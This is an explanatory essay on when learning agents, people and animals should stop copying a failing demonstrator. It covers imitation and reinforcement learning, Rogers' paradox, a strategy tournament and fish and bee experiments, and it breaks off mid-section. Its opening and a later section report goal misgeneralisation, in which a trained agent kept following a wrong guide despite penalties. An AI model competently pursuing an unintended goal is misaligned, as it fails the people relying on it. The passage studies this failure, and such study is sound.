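# When AI Agents Should Stop Copying a Failing Demonstrator

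## What is copying a demonstrator, and how does it fail?

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a DeepMind experiment in which a trained agent moved through a simulated landscape and had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order. The agent followed a guide that visited the spheres in the wrong order, and kept following it despite repeated penalties that it could observe.

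Copying usually serves a learner far better than that. *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of fish, which find safe food in new surroundings by watching where other fish gather. People, too, learn most of their skills from others. A demonstrator is whoever or whatever an agent copies: a person, an animal, a program, another agent or a written example. An agent that copies doesn't have to search for itself, but it also picks up the demonstrator's mistakes, and it ends up worse off if it copies for too long. Since the 1980s, researchers have studied when and whom people and animals copy, and *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* (2025) counts at least 26 strategies that they have documented. Builders of AI agents have run into the same problem, because much of what those agents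 do also comes from copying.

### Learning from others and learning alone

An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. In a modern AI agent, the policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A payoff is what an agent receives for an action. In machine learning, it is usually called a reward, and it is a number. For example, in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) set the reward at plus one for entering the right sphere and minus one for entering a wrong one.

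A person can train an agent by scoring its behaviour or by showing it what to do. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) is a course built around these two methods. The first is reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and training adjusts its weights to make those with good results more likely. The second is imitation learning, in which training adjusts the weights until the agent reproduces recorded actions.

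Biologists make a similar distinction between social learning, which is learning from what others do or the results they get, and individual learning, which is learning from one's own trials. An animal can combine the two. If it copies a neighbour's choice of food and then falls ill, it has learned socially what to try and individually not to try it again. Imitation learning is a narrow kind of social learning because a developer picks the demonstrator and provides the recordings, whereas a fish in a stream or an agent among other agents has to work out for itself who is worth watching.

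### Three places where copying happens

An AI system can copy a demonstrator during training, when demonstrations shape its weights. The demonstrator's habits become the agent's own policy, so the agent keeps following them without deciding to, even if the demonstrator is gone. To stop the copying, someone has to change the data or the training method.

Copying can also happen at run time, when a trained agent with fixed weights watches a live demonstrator. Bhoopchand and colleagues contrast this with earlier methods that trained agents by having them copy. Their agent, trained by reinforcement learning, could watch a demonstrator in a landscape it had never seen and reproduce the route within the same episode. It was rewarded for reaching the right spheres, not for copying, and it learned to follow because following led to those spheres. But Ndousse and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement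 learners mostly fail to make use of skilled neighbours.

The remaining place is a language model's context, the text it reads before it answers. This text may include worked examples, other models' answers or a log of the model's own earlier attempts. The weights stay fixed here as well, but here the habit of copying comes largely from training on text, where continuing a pattern is often the correct prediction even if the pattern is bad. Small models even repeat a command they have just seen fail, an effect that *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measured.

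A result about one of these places may not hold for the others, because correction would depend on something different in each. In training, it would depend on the algorithm that updates the weights, and at run time on what the network has learned to do with its memory of recent rewards. In context, it would depend on how the model interprets text that may contain no rewards.

Experiments also show directly that the same material can affect a model differently when it is in the context than when the model is trained on it. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash a set of invented celebrities, each with a name followed by a description, and then asked for the name that matched a description. The model answered almost perfectly with the whole set in its context, but scored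 close to zero after further training on the same set with nothing in context. On artificial grammars, however, *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that further training did better than context on strings like those the model had learned from, and that the two did equally well on strings of a different kind. Neither experiment included a bad demonstrator. They give reason for caution about applying results from one setting to the other, but they don't indicate whether an agent is more willing to stop copying demonstrations in its context or those it was trained on.

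### Four ways a demonstrator fails

Some demonstrators never had the skill. A novice steering a robot, or a prompt full of wrong worked examples, misleads the copier, and the clearest sign is that the copier's own payoff is poor from the first step. A learner that can see the demonstrator's payoff may be able to avoid those poor results. *The Role of Intelligence in Social Learning* describes payoff-based rules, under which the level of imitation depends on how well the demonstrator has recently done. A learner that can't see payoffs can still count how often the demonstrator is right. *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, a study of how children decide whom to trust, notes that this requires both a track record and some independent knowledge. A complete beginner has neither, so it can't judge the demonstrator this way.

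Other demonstrators are skilled at behaviour that used to work but no longer does because the world has changed. According to *Social learning and memory*, one of the most consistent results in research on the evolution of social learning is that copying is most useful in fairly stable surroundings, and that faster change calls for more innovation. The learner could notice that an action has stopped working while the demonstrator keeps doing it. The demonstrator's own results also get worse, which is a second warning if the learner can see them. Recordings and written examples are the worst sources to copy in this case because they cannot adapt. A live demonstrator might adapt, and a learner that had already stopped watching would miss the new solution.

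Copying can also fail when the demonstrator performs well, because it pursues a different goal or acts on information that the learner lacks. This failure is harder to detect. The demonstrator's payoff stays high, so a rule of copying the successful offers no protection. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) gives the example of a person who moves around an obstacle that the robot cannot sense. The robot learns the detour and keeps making it when no obstacle is there. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) calls the loss from such hidden information the imitation gap. Missing information seems to be a main cause of poor imitation. When *RAIL* (2026) gave students the same information as their teachers, four standard imitation methods matched or approached the teacher's performance in all four test environments.

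A learner could detect this kind of demonstrator in two ways. It may find that an action earns it less than the same action earns the demonstrator. Or it may see the demonstrator act differently in situations that look identical to the learner, which suggests that the demonstrator is reacting to something the learner can't see, or is erratic. When the problem is a difference in goals, a cue about how similar the two are can help the learner before it receives any payoff. *The Evolution of Facultative Conformity Based on Similarity* models learners who receive an imperfect signal of whether the demonstrators' best option is also their own.

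Finally, a competent demonstrator can go wrong partway through. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), an early report on the DeepMind agent, includes a run in which the guide walked a correct route for 900 time steps and then an incorrect one, and the agent kept following. To the learner, this looks a lot like a change in the world, because following used to work and now does not. When the world changes, though, the demonstrator is doing the same thing with worse results, and the learner has to search again or find a better-informed guide. When the demonstrator goes wrong, it is doing something new and its old behaviour would still work, so a learner with a good memory can go back to what it saw at the start.

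A long good record makes a late failure harder to spot. A demonstrator that takes ninety correct steps and then ten wrong ones still averages 90 per cent, so a learner that relies on the lifetime average will keep copying it. Giving more weight to recent results fixes this but causes more false alarms.

### Following too long and quitting too soon

An agent defers when it chooses what the demonstrator does or says over what it would choose alone. Deference can be observed only when the two differ. An agent that goes left after a guide does is not deferring if it would have gone left anyway.

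Deference is payoff-sensitive if it falls when following earns less than acting alone would. It is calibrated if its strength matches how often the demonstrator is better at the task than the agent. An agent can have one property without the other. Suppose an agent meets ten demonstrators, seven of them better at the task than it is, and follows each one seven times in ten. Its deference looks calibrated on average, but it follows the three bad demonstrators as readily as the seven good ones. Another agent might follow good demonstrators nine times in ten and bad ones eight times in ten, which makes it payoff-sensitive but still far too trusting.

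A learner can fail by following a bad guide too long or by quitting a good one too soon. Any stopping rule that reduces one risk increases the other, because results are noisy and even a good guide makes mistakes. Take a guide that is right on 80 per cent of steps and another that is right on 20 per cent, with each step independent of the last. A learner that quits after two errors in a row will leave the bad guide after about 3 steps on average, and the good one after about 30. If it waits for three errors in a row, those averages rise to about 5 and 155. Waiting for the third error adds only about two steps with the bad guide, which is a small loss unless a single wrong step could wreck the robot.

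To decide whether to keep following a demonstrator, the learner needs to know how much reward it would earn alone, which it doesn't find out while following. The comparison is easy when following brings penalties and standing still brings none. But if following earns a small reward, less than the learner could earn alone, the learner may never notice the problem unless it sometimes tries its own way.

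People copy both too little and too much. Cruz y Celis Peniche (2026) notes in *Risk perception is unlikely to drive underuse of social information* that participants in laboratory experiments consistently copy less than would be best for them, while outside the laboratory, people imitate celebrities in matters unrelated to their success, such as an athlete's choice of underwear. Pairing an AI agent only with a bad demonstrator is therefore a poor test, because an agent that ignores everyone would pass it.

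### Why pure imitation learning cannot tell a learner to stop

The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning, which fits a policy directly to recorded pairs of situations and actions. Santana writes its objective as

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim p_E}\left[\ell\big(a, f(s,\theta)\big)\right]$$

Here $s$ is a situation the expert met, $a$ is the action the expert took in it, $f(s,\theta)$ is the output of the learner's policy with weights $\theta$, and $\ell$ measures the mismatch between $a$ and $f(s,\theta)$. Training looks for the weights that minimize the average mismatch over the expert's behaviour, $p_E$. The formula has no term for the action's reward because, as Santana notes, the method assumes that the expert acts optimally. *Learning from Observation* (2025) likewise starts its notation for imitation learning from a decision problem with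 the reward removed.

A comparison of the updates to the weights makes the gap easier to see. When the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions, cloning moves the weights in the direction

$$\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

which makes each recorded action $a_t$ more probable in its situation $s_t$. The basic update of reinforcement learning, in the form that Ndousse and colleagues use, applies to the agent's own actions and has one more factor:

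$$\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, R_t$$

$R_t$ is the total reward that arrives after step $t$, with later rewards usually counting for less. If $R_t$ is negative, the update makes the action less likely. Cloning in effect sets $R_t$ to one for every step, so a recording in which the demonstrator gains ten points affects the weights as strongly as one in which it loses ten. If a learner began to depart from a failing demonstrator, its mismatch with the demonstrator would increase, and further training would make it copy the demonstrator again.

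Low mismatch does not reliably indicate success even when the demonstrator is good, because the learner may drift into situations that the recordings do not cover, as *Physical AI* (2026) points out. A flawed demonstrator creates a more basic problem. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) observes that imitation learning does not generally aim to outdo the expert, and that an expert's errors can pass into the learner's behaviour. Some of the methods it surveys adjust the expert's influence according to how reliable the data seem, which plain cloning does not do. Another family, inverse reinforcement learning, tries to infer the expert's reward from the demonstrations. This can help when the expert is clumsy, but it is less useful when the expert has a different goal from the intended one, because it recovers the expert's goal.

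Reinforcement learning has the missing factor, and Ndousse and colleagues report that their trained agents followed experts only when following was rewarding, "which pure imitation learning cannot do". But the agent that followed its guide through the wrong spheres had also learned by reinforcement, from correct rewards. The experts it met in training were nearly perfect, so following the guide earned about as much as finding the right order. Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal once conditions differ from those of training. The agent's weights were fixed after training, so it received a penalty only as another observation, and it had never needed to treat one as a reason to leave a guide.

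## When does copying stop paying, in theory?

An agent trained only with nearly perfect guides gains nothing by learning when to stop following one. Evolution has a similar limit, because animals that stop following bad guides have more offspring only where bad guides are fairly common. Since the 1980s, biologists and anthropologists have used simple mathematical models to work out when copying is beneficial. One of the best-known models is about an imaginary species called the snerdwump.

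### Rogers' paradox

*Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers 1988) describes imaginary creatures called snerdwumps, each of which learns in one of two ways. Individual learners study the world for themselves, which lowers their fitness somewhat but always leads them to the right behaviour. Copiers adopt the behaviour of a random member of the previous generation, which in the simplest version doesn't lower their fitness. Offspring inherit their parents' way of learning, so whichever way gives higher fitness will spread.

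Suppose the world changes with probability $u$ in each generation, and a change makes every older behaviour wrong. A right behaviour earns $b$, a wrong one earns nothing, and individual learning reduces earnings by $c$. An individual learner therefore earns $b-c$, whatever the others do. Rogers included a penalty for wrong behaviour, but in his version too an outdated behaviour earns zero on average.

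A copier's earnings depend on $q$, the share of the population that copies. Call the chance that a copier is right $S$. To be right, it needs a demonstrator that was right in the previous generation and a world that hasn't changed since. With probability $1-q$ the demonstrator was an individual learner, and so certainly right. With probability $q$ it was another copier, which was right with probability $S$. Once the population has settled down,

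$$S=(1-u)\big[(1-q)+qS\big]$$

and solving for $S$ gives

$$S=\frac{(1-u)(1-q)}{1-q(1-u)}$$

Rogers derived this expression by tracing each copied behaviour back to the individual who first learned it from the world. That learning happened $\tau$ generations ago with probability $q^{\tau-1}(1-q)$, and the behaviour is still right with probability $(1-u)^{\tau}$. Summing the product of these probabilities over all $\tau$ gives the same fraction.

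A lone copier among individual learners does very well. It is right with probability $1-u$ and pays nothing. As copiers multiply, more of them copy other copiers, and their information gets older. If everyone copied, nobody would notice a change in the world, and $S$ would fall to zero. Copying therefore spreads until it earns exactly as much as learning alone, which means that $bS=b-c$, or

$$S=1-\frac{c}{b}$$

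If $u=0.1$ and $c/b=0.4$, individual learners get a payoff of $0.6b$ and the first copier gets $0.9b$. Copying spreads until $S$ drops to 0.6, at a $q$ of about 0.83. Everyone then gets $0.6b$, the same as before there were any copiers, and the average copied behaviour is six generations old.

The teaching notes *Does Culture Evolve?* point out that the population gains for a while as copying spreads. With these numbers, the average payoff peaks at about $0.71b$, when roughly 55 per cent of the population copies. But a copier still earns more than an individual learner at that point, so copying keeps spreading until the gain is gone. This result became known as Rogers' paradox because people seem to owe so much of their success to learning from one another.

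Faster change reduces the share of copiers without lowering anyone's payoff. If $u$ rises to 0.3, the share falls to about 36 per cent, and everyone still gets $0.6b$. Copying dies out only when $u$ reaches $c/b$, here 40 per cent per generation, because even a lone copier then does no better than the individual learners around it.

In *Model 18*, an online tutorial that simulates the process with 10,000 agents, individual learners find the right behaviour only half the time, and the share of copiers fluctuates around 80 per cent. Each change in the world makes all the copiers wrong at once, which gives individual learners the advantage. The copiers then recover while the world stays the same.

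The balance also varies between behaviours. The share of the population whose behaviour is up to date is $(1-c/b)/(1-u)$, or two-thirds in the example. Rogers expected people's choice of what to hunt to match their surroundings closely, because the supply of game can change faster than tradition does. He expected hunting techniques to match poorly, because they are hard to invent and slow to go out of date. He warned that these conclusions, unlike the paradox itself, depend on how realistic the model is.

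### Copying first and then checking

Rogers listed several things his model left out. For example, successful snerdwumps are no more likely than others to be demonstrators, and snerdwumps don't choose how to learn based on how good the available information is. *Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) relaxed the second of these assumptions. Its critical social learner copies first and learns alone only if the copied behaviour turns out badly.

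Suppose that the whole population learns this way and notices every failure. Everyone then ends each generation with the right behaviour, so the next generation has only good demonstrators to copy. In nine generations out of ten, the world stays the same and copying gives the full payoff $b$. In the tenth, copying fails, and everyone notices and tries alone, which lowers their payoff by $c$. The average payoff is $b-uc$, or $0.96b$ with the same numbers as before. A learner that always tried alone first would lose $c$ in every generation.

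Enquist and colleagues found that this strategy always beats pure copying and usually beats pure individual learning. Once common, it resists invasion by the other two unless copying is very inaccurate, the world changes very fast, or copying carries a much larger penalty than learning alone. In *Model 18*, critical learners almost entirely replace the other types, and they do better as they become more common, whereas pure copiers do worse. Individual learning often fails in that simulation, so a population of critical learners accumulates right answers as long as the world stays the same.

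All of this assumes that a learner can tell when a copied behaviour has failed. Suppose instead that it notices a failure with probability $d$. Let $Q$ be the share of the population that ends a generation with the right behaviour. A copied behaviour is right with probability $(1-u)Q$, and learners notice and correct a fraction $d$ of the rest, so

$$Q=(1-u)Q+d\,\big[1-(1-u)Q\big]$$

Solving for $Q$ and subtracting the cost of the corrections gives the average payoff:

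$$W=\frac{d\,(b-uc)}{u+(1-u)\,d}$$

When $d=1$, this is the $0.96b$ found above. When learners notice half of all failures, it is about $0.87b$, still much higher than $0.6b$, partly because one generation may catch an error that the previous one missed. But the payoff drops steeply at low values of $d$. If learners notice fewer than one failure in seven, they do worse than individual learners, who then spread until the population's payoff is back at $0.6b$. When $d=0$, critical learners are just copiers, and a population of only critical learners has a payoff of zero.

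These learners differ from Rogers' copiers only in checking whether a copied behaviour works, so the whole gain from copying depends on that check. Some behaviours are easier to check than others. Someone who copies a way of lighting a fire soon sees whether the fire lights, but someone who copies a cold remedy will recover whether or not it works, and may credit the remedy.

False alarms matter less here than missed failures. A learner that rejects a good behaviour loses $c$, or $0.4b$, finding it again, whereas one that keeps a bad behaviour forgoes the $0.6b$ it could have gained by starting over and may also pass the bad behaviour on. If learners caught every failure but also rejected a fifth of the good behaviours they copied, they would average about $0.89b$, slightly more than if they missed half the failures and raised no false alarms.

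### How many failures to accept

A snerdwump gets one clear result per generation, but most learners get a series of noisy results and have to decide how many bad ones to accept before they stop copying. The example below uses invented numbers to show how they could decide.

A learner follows a demonstrator that is either good, in which case following succeeds 80 per cent of the time, or failed, in which case it succeeds 20 per cent of the time. The learner would succeed 50 per cent of the time alone. Before it starts, it puts the chance that the demonstrator has failed at 5 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 19. Each unsuccessful step is four times as likely with a failed demonstrator as with a good one, so it multiplies those odds by four. After $n$ failures in a row,

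$$\frac{P(\text{failed})}{P(\text{good})}=\frac{0.05}{0.95}\times\left(\frac{0.8}{0.2}\right)^{n}=\frac{4^{n}}{19}$$

Following is worse than acting alone once this ratio is above one. After two failures, the chance that the demonstrator has failed is 46 per cent, and following still succeeds 53 per cent of the time on average. After three, that chance is 77 per cent and following succeeds only 34 per cent of the time, so the learner should quit. Changing the numbers changes the answer:

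| Good demonstrator succeeds | Failed demonstrator succeeds | Learner alone succeeds | Initial chance of failure | Failures in a row before quitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 50% | 5% | 3 |
| 80% | 20% | 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 20% | 70% | 5% | 1 |
| 80% | 20% | 30% | 5% | 4 |
| 60% | 40% | 50% | 5% | 8 |

The initial chance of failure matters little, since making it fifty times smaller adds only two steps. The learner's own skill matters more, and a learner that does nearly as well alone should stop copying at the first failure. The gap between good and failed demonstrators also matters a lot. When their success rates are 60 and 40 per cent, each failure multiplies the odds that the demonstrator has failed by only 1.5, and it takes eight in a row to outweigh the learner's initial trust.

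Each success cancels one failure. In the original example, the learner should stop copying when failures outnumber successes by three. A demonstrator that has failed from the start reaches that margin after 5 steps on average, and a good one has a 1.6 per cent chance of ever reaching it. With the 60 and 40 per cent rates, the learner needs a margin of eight. It then takes 40 steps on average to leave a failed demonstrator and has a 4 per cent chance of ever leaving a good one.

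This rule has a flaw if the demonstrator can go wrong partway through. After 20 straight successes, the learner would quit only at the 23rd straight failure. That makes sense only if a demonstrator that starts good always stays good. Suppose a good demonstrator has a 1 per cent chance of failing permanently at each step. The learner can then never be certain that the demonstrator is still good, and three straight failures are enough to make it quit, however long the perfect record before them.

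The opposite extreme is a learner that puts the initial chance of failure at zero. Zero multiplied by four is still zero, so no number of failures would make it stop copying. DeepMind's sphere-visiting agent behaved much like this, although nobody has shown that it calculates odds.

### Rules for when and whom to copy

A learner with several possible demonstrators also has to choose whom to copy. The biologist Kevin Laland sorted the rules a learner might use into "when" strategies and "who" strategies. The "when" strategies are to copy when one's established behaviour isn't working, when learning alone is hard or risky, and when one is uncertain. The "who" strategies include copying the majority, successful individuals, relatives, friends, older individuals, or anyone doing better than oneself.

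The "when" strategies are mostly about starting to copy and give little help with stopping. If a copied behaviour stops working, a learner that follows the rule to copy when established behaviour fails may just switch to another demonstrator. Laland tentatively suggested that animals turn to copying when their unlearned habits and their own learning have failed, and try something new only when copying has failed as well. The critical social learner copies much earlier, but it too explores for itself once copying has failed.

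The "who" strategies fail in different circumstances. Just after the world changes, most of the population still does what used to work, so copying the majority is a poor choice when the choice matters most. Relatives are useful demonstrators because they tend to live in the same surroundings and benefit from the same things, but their information may be just as outdated. Copying successful individuals avoids some outdated behaviour, although it may not be clear which of their habits made them successful.

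Even a rule based directly on payoffs can spread the worse action when payoffs depend on luck. Suppose a safe action always yields 4, while a risky one yields 5 on 60 per cent of tries and nothing on the rest, for an average of 3. Learners meet in pairs, compare their latest payoffs, and copy whoever did better. When a safe player meets a risky one, the safe player switches 60 per cent of the time and the risky player switches the other 40 per cent, so the population drifts towards the risky action despite its lower average.

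The economist Karl Schlag found a rule that avoids this problem, which he called proportional imitation. A learner copies someone who did better with a probability proportional to the difference between their payoffs. In the example, the safe player sees an advantage of 1 on 60 per cent of meetings, for an average pull of 0.6 towards risk. The risky player sees an advantage of 4 on 40 per cent of meetings, for an average pull of 1.6 towards safety. The population now moves towards the better action. More generally, if the two actions pay $X$ and $Y$ on a given occasion, the net movement towards $Y$ is proportional to

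$$E\big[\max(0,Y-X)\big]-E\big[\max(0,X-Y)\big]=E[Y]-E[X]$$

Lucky and unlucky results cancel out, and only the difference in average payoff remains.

Proportional imitation requires a learner to see another individual's payoff and measure how much better it is than its own. Schlag showed that a simpler rule works as well in the long run. A learner keeps its current behaviour with a probability that rises with its own payoff, and otherwise copies someone at random. Laland calls this "copy if dissatisfied" and thinks animals are more likely to use it than proportional imitation, because they don't need to know anyone else's payoff.

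The difference between these two rules matters when a demonstrator fails. If a learner already does what its demonstrator does, both payoffs fall together. Under proportional imitation, the learner compares the two payoffs, finds no difference on average and has no reason to change. Under "copy if dissatisfied", the drop in its own payoff is enough to make the learner look for another demonstrator, although it may well pick another bad one.

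### The social learning strategies tournament

Rendell and colleagues (2010), in *Why Copy Others?*, ran a tournament to compare far more strategies than anyone could analyse with equations. They offered a €10,000 prize and received 104 entries, each a set of instructions for a simulated agent. Researchers have since run language models in a version of the same tournament.

The simulated world offered 100 behaviours. A few had high payoffs and most had low ones, and each payoff had a fixed chance of changing every round. Each round, an agent made one of three moves. "Innovate" revealed the exact payoff of a behaviour new to the agent. "Observe" showed what another agent was doing and roughly what it earned, though either could be wrong. "Exploit" performed a behaviour the agent already knew, and was the only move that earned anything. Each agent had a one in 50 chance of dying every round,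 and agents with higher average earnings were more likely to produce the replacements. A strategy's score was its average share of the population over the last quarter of each 10,000-round simulation.

The entries first competed in pairs, and the ten best then competed together under a range of conditions. The winner at both stages was "discountmachine", by Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap, which learned almost entirely by observing. Rendell and colleagues found that the share of an entry's learning moves that were observations was one of the two best predictors of its score among the measures they examined. This surprised the organisers, because innovating took no more time than observing and was more accurate. Agents also learned no new behaviour from 53 per cent of their observations in the paired contests, mostly because they already knew what they saw.

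Copying won because agents usually exploit the best behaviour they know, so an observer sees behaviours that others have already selected and doesn't have to test the alternatives. The payoffs in the tournament followed an exponential distribution. If their average is 1, an innovator can expect a payoff of 1, but the better of two random behaviours averages 1.5 and the best of five averages about 2.3. To test this explanation, Rendell and colleagues changed the simulation so that copiers could no longer benefit from this selection, and copying then did poorly.

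Copiers in the tournament could leave much of the checking to others because demonstrators acted as a filter, noticing when a behaviour stopped working and switching to a better one. This filter fails when the demonstrator does. A recording can't switch, and a demonstrator with a different goal selects behaviours that may be of no use to the learner.

Discountmachine had some protection against outdated information. It estimated the present value of a behaviour from the payoff $w$ that it had learned $i$ rounds earlier, using

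$$w_{\text{expected}}=w\,(1-p)^i+\bar{w}\,\big[1-(1-p)^i\big]$$

where $p$ is the estimated chance that a payoff changes in a given round and $\bar{w}$ is the estimated average payoff of all behaviours. Suppose that a behaviour paid 10 when the agent last checked, five rounds ago, and that the average is 2. If payoffs change 1 per cent of the time, the estimate is still about 9.6. If they change 10 per cent of the time, it has fallen to about 6.7. Only discountmachine and the runner-up valued behaviours this way.

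The good strategies also timed their learning better than the weak entries. They spent most rounds exploiting but used falling payoffs as a signal to learn again, and did so within a few rounds of a drop in the average. They then usually copied someone else, which makes sense in a population where others may already have found something better. A learner with a single demonstrator has no one else to copy and would have to explore for itself.

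The tournament challenged Rogers' prediction of a stable mix of copiers and individual learners, because strategies that almost never innovated took over. When Rendell and colleagues matched discountmachine against a version of itself that could only innovate, the innovator could establish itself only once payoffs had a 50 per cent chance of changing each round. Heavy copiers could survive without innovators because copying errors occasionally introduced new behaviours. When the organisers removed those errors, populations of pure copiers could no longer maintain high payoffs.

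Rogers' pessimism about the population as a whole held up better. The strategies that did best in competition tended to earn the least when everyone used them, and strategies that relied heavily on copying lowered average earnings as they spread. Economists call a version of this the free-rider problem. According to the review *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, models of rational agents who can watch one another predict less total exploration than is best for the group, because each agent leaves the exploring to others.

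### When people copy an AI that has copied people

Language models learn from what people write, and people increasingly learn from language models. Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, added this loop to Rogers' model. They simulated 1,000 people in a slowly changing world, along with an AI system that took on the population's average knowledge after each time step. People could learn alone, succeeding about 63 per cent of the time, or learn from the AI without penalty. The population settled at the same level of knowledge as one without AI, even when learning from the AI carried a smaller penalty or was more reliable than learning from other people.

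Collins and colleagues then tried two remedies. In one, people lost access to the AI whenever they could expect to do better alone. This greatly reduced their reliance on it but left the population no better informed. In the other, people used the critical social learner's strategy of looking at the AI's answer first and learning alone if it was wrong. The population ended up knowing more, though the gain was smaller when the world changed very quickly.

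The difference probably comes from what each remedy adds. Restricting access prevents people from using the AI when it is worse than learning alone, but whenever it is better, they switch to it and stop gathering the new information that made it better. Checking an answer gives a person two chances to be right. If the AI is right 58 per cent of the time and the person alone gets 63 per cent of the remaining cases right, the person will be right about 84 per cent of the time. As with the snerdwumps, this calculation assumes that people recognize a wrong answer.

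Collins and colleagues also varied how the AI learned. Updating it less often saved money and did little harm up to a point. Beyond that point, the population's knowledge declined, and it declined faster when the world changed quickly. An AI that could also learn directly from the world helped a great deal if it learned cheaply and accurately. If it often reached wrong conclusions, it made the population worse informed unless people checked its answers.

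Relying on the AI could also erode people's ability to learn without it. In one simulation, each use of the AI cut a person's chance of learning successfully alone by a tenth, so ten uses left about 35 per cent of the original chance. The population then did worse than when critical learners kept their skills. Knowledge stayed high if people could also learn from one another, because they gradually switched to human demonstrators, even though learning from humans took more resources. A learner that never acts alone may therefore lose the ability that makes noticing a bad demonstrator useful.

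In *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?*, Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) moved the job of judging demonstrators from the learner to a central program. Their simulated people could learn alone, from nearby people, or from three AI systems that each learned from a different part of the population. When people picked a source at random, the population settled at a knowledge level of 0.578, about the same as individual learners would reach. When a program tracked how well every source was doing and assigned each person the best one available, the level rose to 0.926. Individual learners rarely have such a record of everyone's performance.

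Real people may need such help. Bhatt and colleagues also asked 80 participants to answer mathematics questions, and let them give up points to hand a question to an AI or another person. Participants who chose freely got 58 per cent right, slightly below the 60 per cent scored by a separate group with no help. Those who received suggestions about when to hand over got 61 per cent, and the score rose to 65 per cent when a mistake forced them to hand over the next question of the same type. The differences are small, but the most effective rule was a simple response to failure. It worked in the opposite direction from the rules above, because a person's own mistake was the signal to start relying on someone else.

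## When do animals stop copying?

The critical social learner described by Enquist and colleagues copies first and gives up any copied behaviour that turns out badly. Biologists test whether real animals do this by letting an animal learn something for itself and then showing it others doing something different, or by changing how much reward the demonstrators get. Most of these experiments test whether an animal will start copying, and few follow it after a copied behaviour begins to fail, so the evidence about stopping is often indirect.

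### When animals trust their own knowledge

Nine-spined sticklebacks are small fish that can tell which of two feeders is richer by watching other fish eat. In *Nine-spined sticklebacks exploit the most reliable source*, van Bergen, Coolen and Laland (2004) tested what the fish do when this information conflicts with their own experience. They gave sticklebacks 18 training sessions with two feeders, one of which delivered food three times as often as the other. Each fish then watched demonstrators feed with the rich and poor feeders swapped. The researchers removed the demonstrators and the food, and recorded which feeder the fish went to first.

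One experiment, with 63 fish at this stage, varied how consistently the same feeder had been the rich one. In another, with 87 fish, the same feeder had always been rich, but up to a week passed before the demonstration.

| Fish's own experience | Days since training | Followed own experience | Followed demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% reliable | 1 | 19 | 4 |
| 78% reliable | 1 | 10 | 10 |
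| 56% reliable | 1 | 7 | 13 |
| 100% reliable (second experiment) | 1 | 19 | 4 |
| 100% reliable | 3 | 13 | 9 |
| 100% reliable | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 100% reliable | 7 | 4 | 18 |

Most of the fish trusted day-old knowledge over what they had just seen, so they weren't simply following the latest information. When that knowledge was a week old, most followed the demonstrators. Unreliable experience had a weaker effect. In the 56 per cent group, 13 of 20 fish followed the demonstrators, a result that could easily be due to chance. That group had also shown no clear preference after training, so it may have had little knowledge to give up.

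Age and uncertainty are hard to separate, because old knowledge is also less certain. The fish may also have forgotten what they learned. van Bergen and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because a closely related species remembers feeding sites for up to eight days. But after seven days, their fish chose much like fish with no experience of their own, so forgetting remains possible. Forgetting might even be useful where food moves often. The final test offered no food, so the experiment can't show what a fish does when a copied choice turns out badly.

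Guppies sometimes abandon knowledge that is recent and reliable. Kendal, Coolen and Laland, in *Adaptive Trade-offs in the Use of Social and Personal Information*, describe an experiment in which guppies learned that food was always in a feeder behind an opaque barrier and never in one in open water. Some of them then watched a shoal eat at the open-water feeder. Going behind the barrier meant losing sight of the shoal, which is dangerous for a small fish. These guppies went to the open-water feeder, and got there faster than fish that had not seen the demonstration. In an earlier version without the barrier, guppies ignored the demonstrators and went where they had found food before. The danger of acting on what they knew seems to have triggered the switch. The evidence is mostly a difference in speed, though, since even guppies that saw no demonstration avoided the barrier.

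Danger can make animals copy less. Bennett Galef and Elaine Whiskin gave rats a choice between cinnamon and cocoa food after each had met another rat that had eaten one of the two foods. Rats that had been exposed to cats were less influenced by what the other rat had eaten than rats that had not. Kendal and colleagues point out that both foods lay across the same open ground, so copying would not have made the trip safer.

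Honeybees face a similar choice between their own memory and another bee's advice. A forager that has found food performs a waggle dance in the hive that indicates the food's direction and distance. According to *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight*, bees that follow a dance will fly back to a site they already know after only a few waggle runs, but fly to a new site only after many. Bees seem to need more evidence to abandon their own knowledge, though it may just take longer to learn a new location than to be reminded of an old one.

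Bees can also combine the dance with their own memory. *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees* describes an experiment in which researchers caught bees that had followed a dance and released them at five other places. The bees first flew the direction and distance indicated by the dance, starting from where they were released. They then searched towards the real location of the food, which they could work out only from their own memory of the landscape.

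Old information, uncertainty and the drawbacks of acting alone can therefore each make an animal more willing to copy. None of these experiments varied all three in the same animals, so they can't show which matters most. Low payoff is another possible trigger, and studies of it must also establish whose payoff matters.

### The demonstrator's payoff or the animal's own

Chimpanzees are reluctant to give up a familiar method, but they may pay some attention to what a demonstrator earns. In *Conservatism and “copy-if-better” in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, van Leeuwen and Call (2016) taught 11 chimpanzees at a research centre in Leipzig to trade one kind of token for a piece of carrot. Each then watched a twelfth chimpanzee trade a different kind, for carrot in one condition and for banana, a more valuable reward, in the other. A third kind of token was also available, so the researchers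 could distinguish copying from trying something new at random.

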